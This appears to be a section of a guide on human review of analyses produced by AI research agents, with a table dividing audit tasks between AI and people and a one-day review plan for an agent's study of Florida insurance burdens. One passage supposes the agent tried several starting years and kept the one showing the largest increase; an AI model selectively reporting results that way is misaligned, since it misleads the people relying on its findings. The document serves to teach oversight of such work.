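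A disagreement doesn't show which analysis is right. The same paper describes a project to reproduce machine-learning papers whose organizers withdrew a claim that one paper was wrong, because their own reproduction had compared running times in different units. Both analyses may also be defensible. The reviewer should therefore change one choice at a time until the two results match, and then judge the choices that caused the difference against the written question.

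### Who should do what

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes three jobs for an AI auditor in science: checking the code, checking that the reported results follow from it, and checking the data. None of these includes deciding whether the analysis answers the question. The evidence supports roughly this division of work:

| Task | Who should lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing reported numbers with code and logs | AI | It can search a long record quickly |
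| Finding code that runs but computes the wrong thing | AI | It found bugs that the Michigan students missed |
| Checking standard statistical requirements | AI, with a person confirming each problem | Experts rated this a strength, but false alarms are common |
| Looking for missing information | Person with a checklist | AI misses real omissions and reports false ones |
| Deciding whether the target quantity and model suit the question | Person | The Michigan agents often missed unsuitable models |
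| Interpreting results and judging what is normal in the field | Person | These were AI reviewers' most consistent weaknesses |

### A review in one day

One of DiscoveryAgent's projects, directed by an economist, reported that homeowners' insurance premiums in Florida rose 83% between 2013 and 2023. The quarter of owners with the lowest incomes spent 6.6% of their income on insurance in 2023, up from 4.9% in 2018. For the quarter with the highest incomes, the share rose from 1.0% to 1.2%. The project concluded that insurance burdens poorer owners most and that the disparity is growing.

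Suppose a state agency wants to use this analysis to design a subsidy, and a reviewer has eight hours to check it:

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | Write down the question and target quantity before reading the code |
| 30 minutes | Start an AI audit of the code and logs, and a blind reanalysis by a different model |
| 1 hour | Check the units and look for people missing from the data |
| 1 hour | Check that the statistical method fits the data |
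| 1 hour | Run the analysis on data with a known answer |
| 1 hour | Compare the original result with the blind reanalysis |
| 1 hour | Read the rejected analyses and try the main alternatives |
| 1 hour | Verify the problems that the AI audit reported |
| 45 minutes | Ask someone who knows the insurance market about remaining doubts, and write the verdict |

The written question comes first because the subsidy is meant for people who can't afford insurance, and some of them may have already dropped it. Suppose insurance would cost five poor owners 4% of their income and another five 10%, for an average of 7%. If the second five cancel their policies, the average among insured owners falls to 4%, although nobody's premium has fallen. The reviewer should find out whether the data include uninsured owners before checking the code.

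The units check starts with whether the 83% increase is adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 31% between 2013 and 2023, so if it is not adjusted, the real increase is only about 40% (1.83/1.31 = 1.40). The poorest group's share of income was 4.9 times the richest group's in 2018 and 5.5 times in 2023, but these ratios are calculated from rounded percentages. The first could be as high as 5.21 and the second as low as 5.24, which would make the increase very small, so the reviewer should get the unrounded figures.

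When checking the method, the reviewer should ask whether the income groups consist of households or neighborhoods. If they consist of neighborhoods, the results describe poor areas, which also contain some richer owners.

For the known-answer test, the reviewer can replace the 2023 premiums with 4.9% of income for everyone in the poorest group and 1.0% for everyone in the richest. The analysis should then show no change in either group's burden since 2018. If it shows an increase, the code may be treating the two years differently.

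The rejected analyses may explain why the premium figures start in 2013 and the income shares in 2018. There could be a good reason, such as the date suitable income data became available. But if the agent tried several starting years and kept the one with the largest increase, the reviewer should report the results for every year it tried.

The reviewer doesn't have to finish the list. If the first two hours show that the code measures the burden on insured owners but the agency needs to know about all owners, the reviewer should send the analysis back for a new plan, because the later checks would only test an answer to the wrong question.
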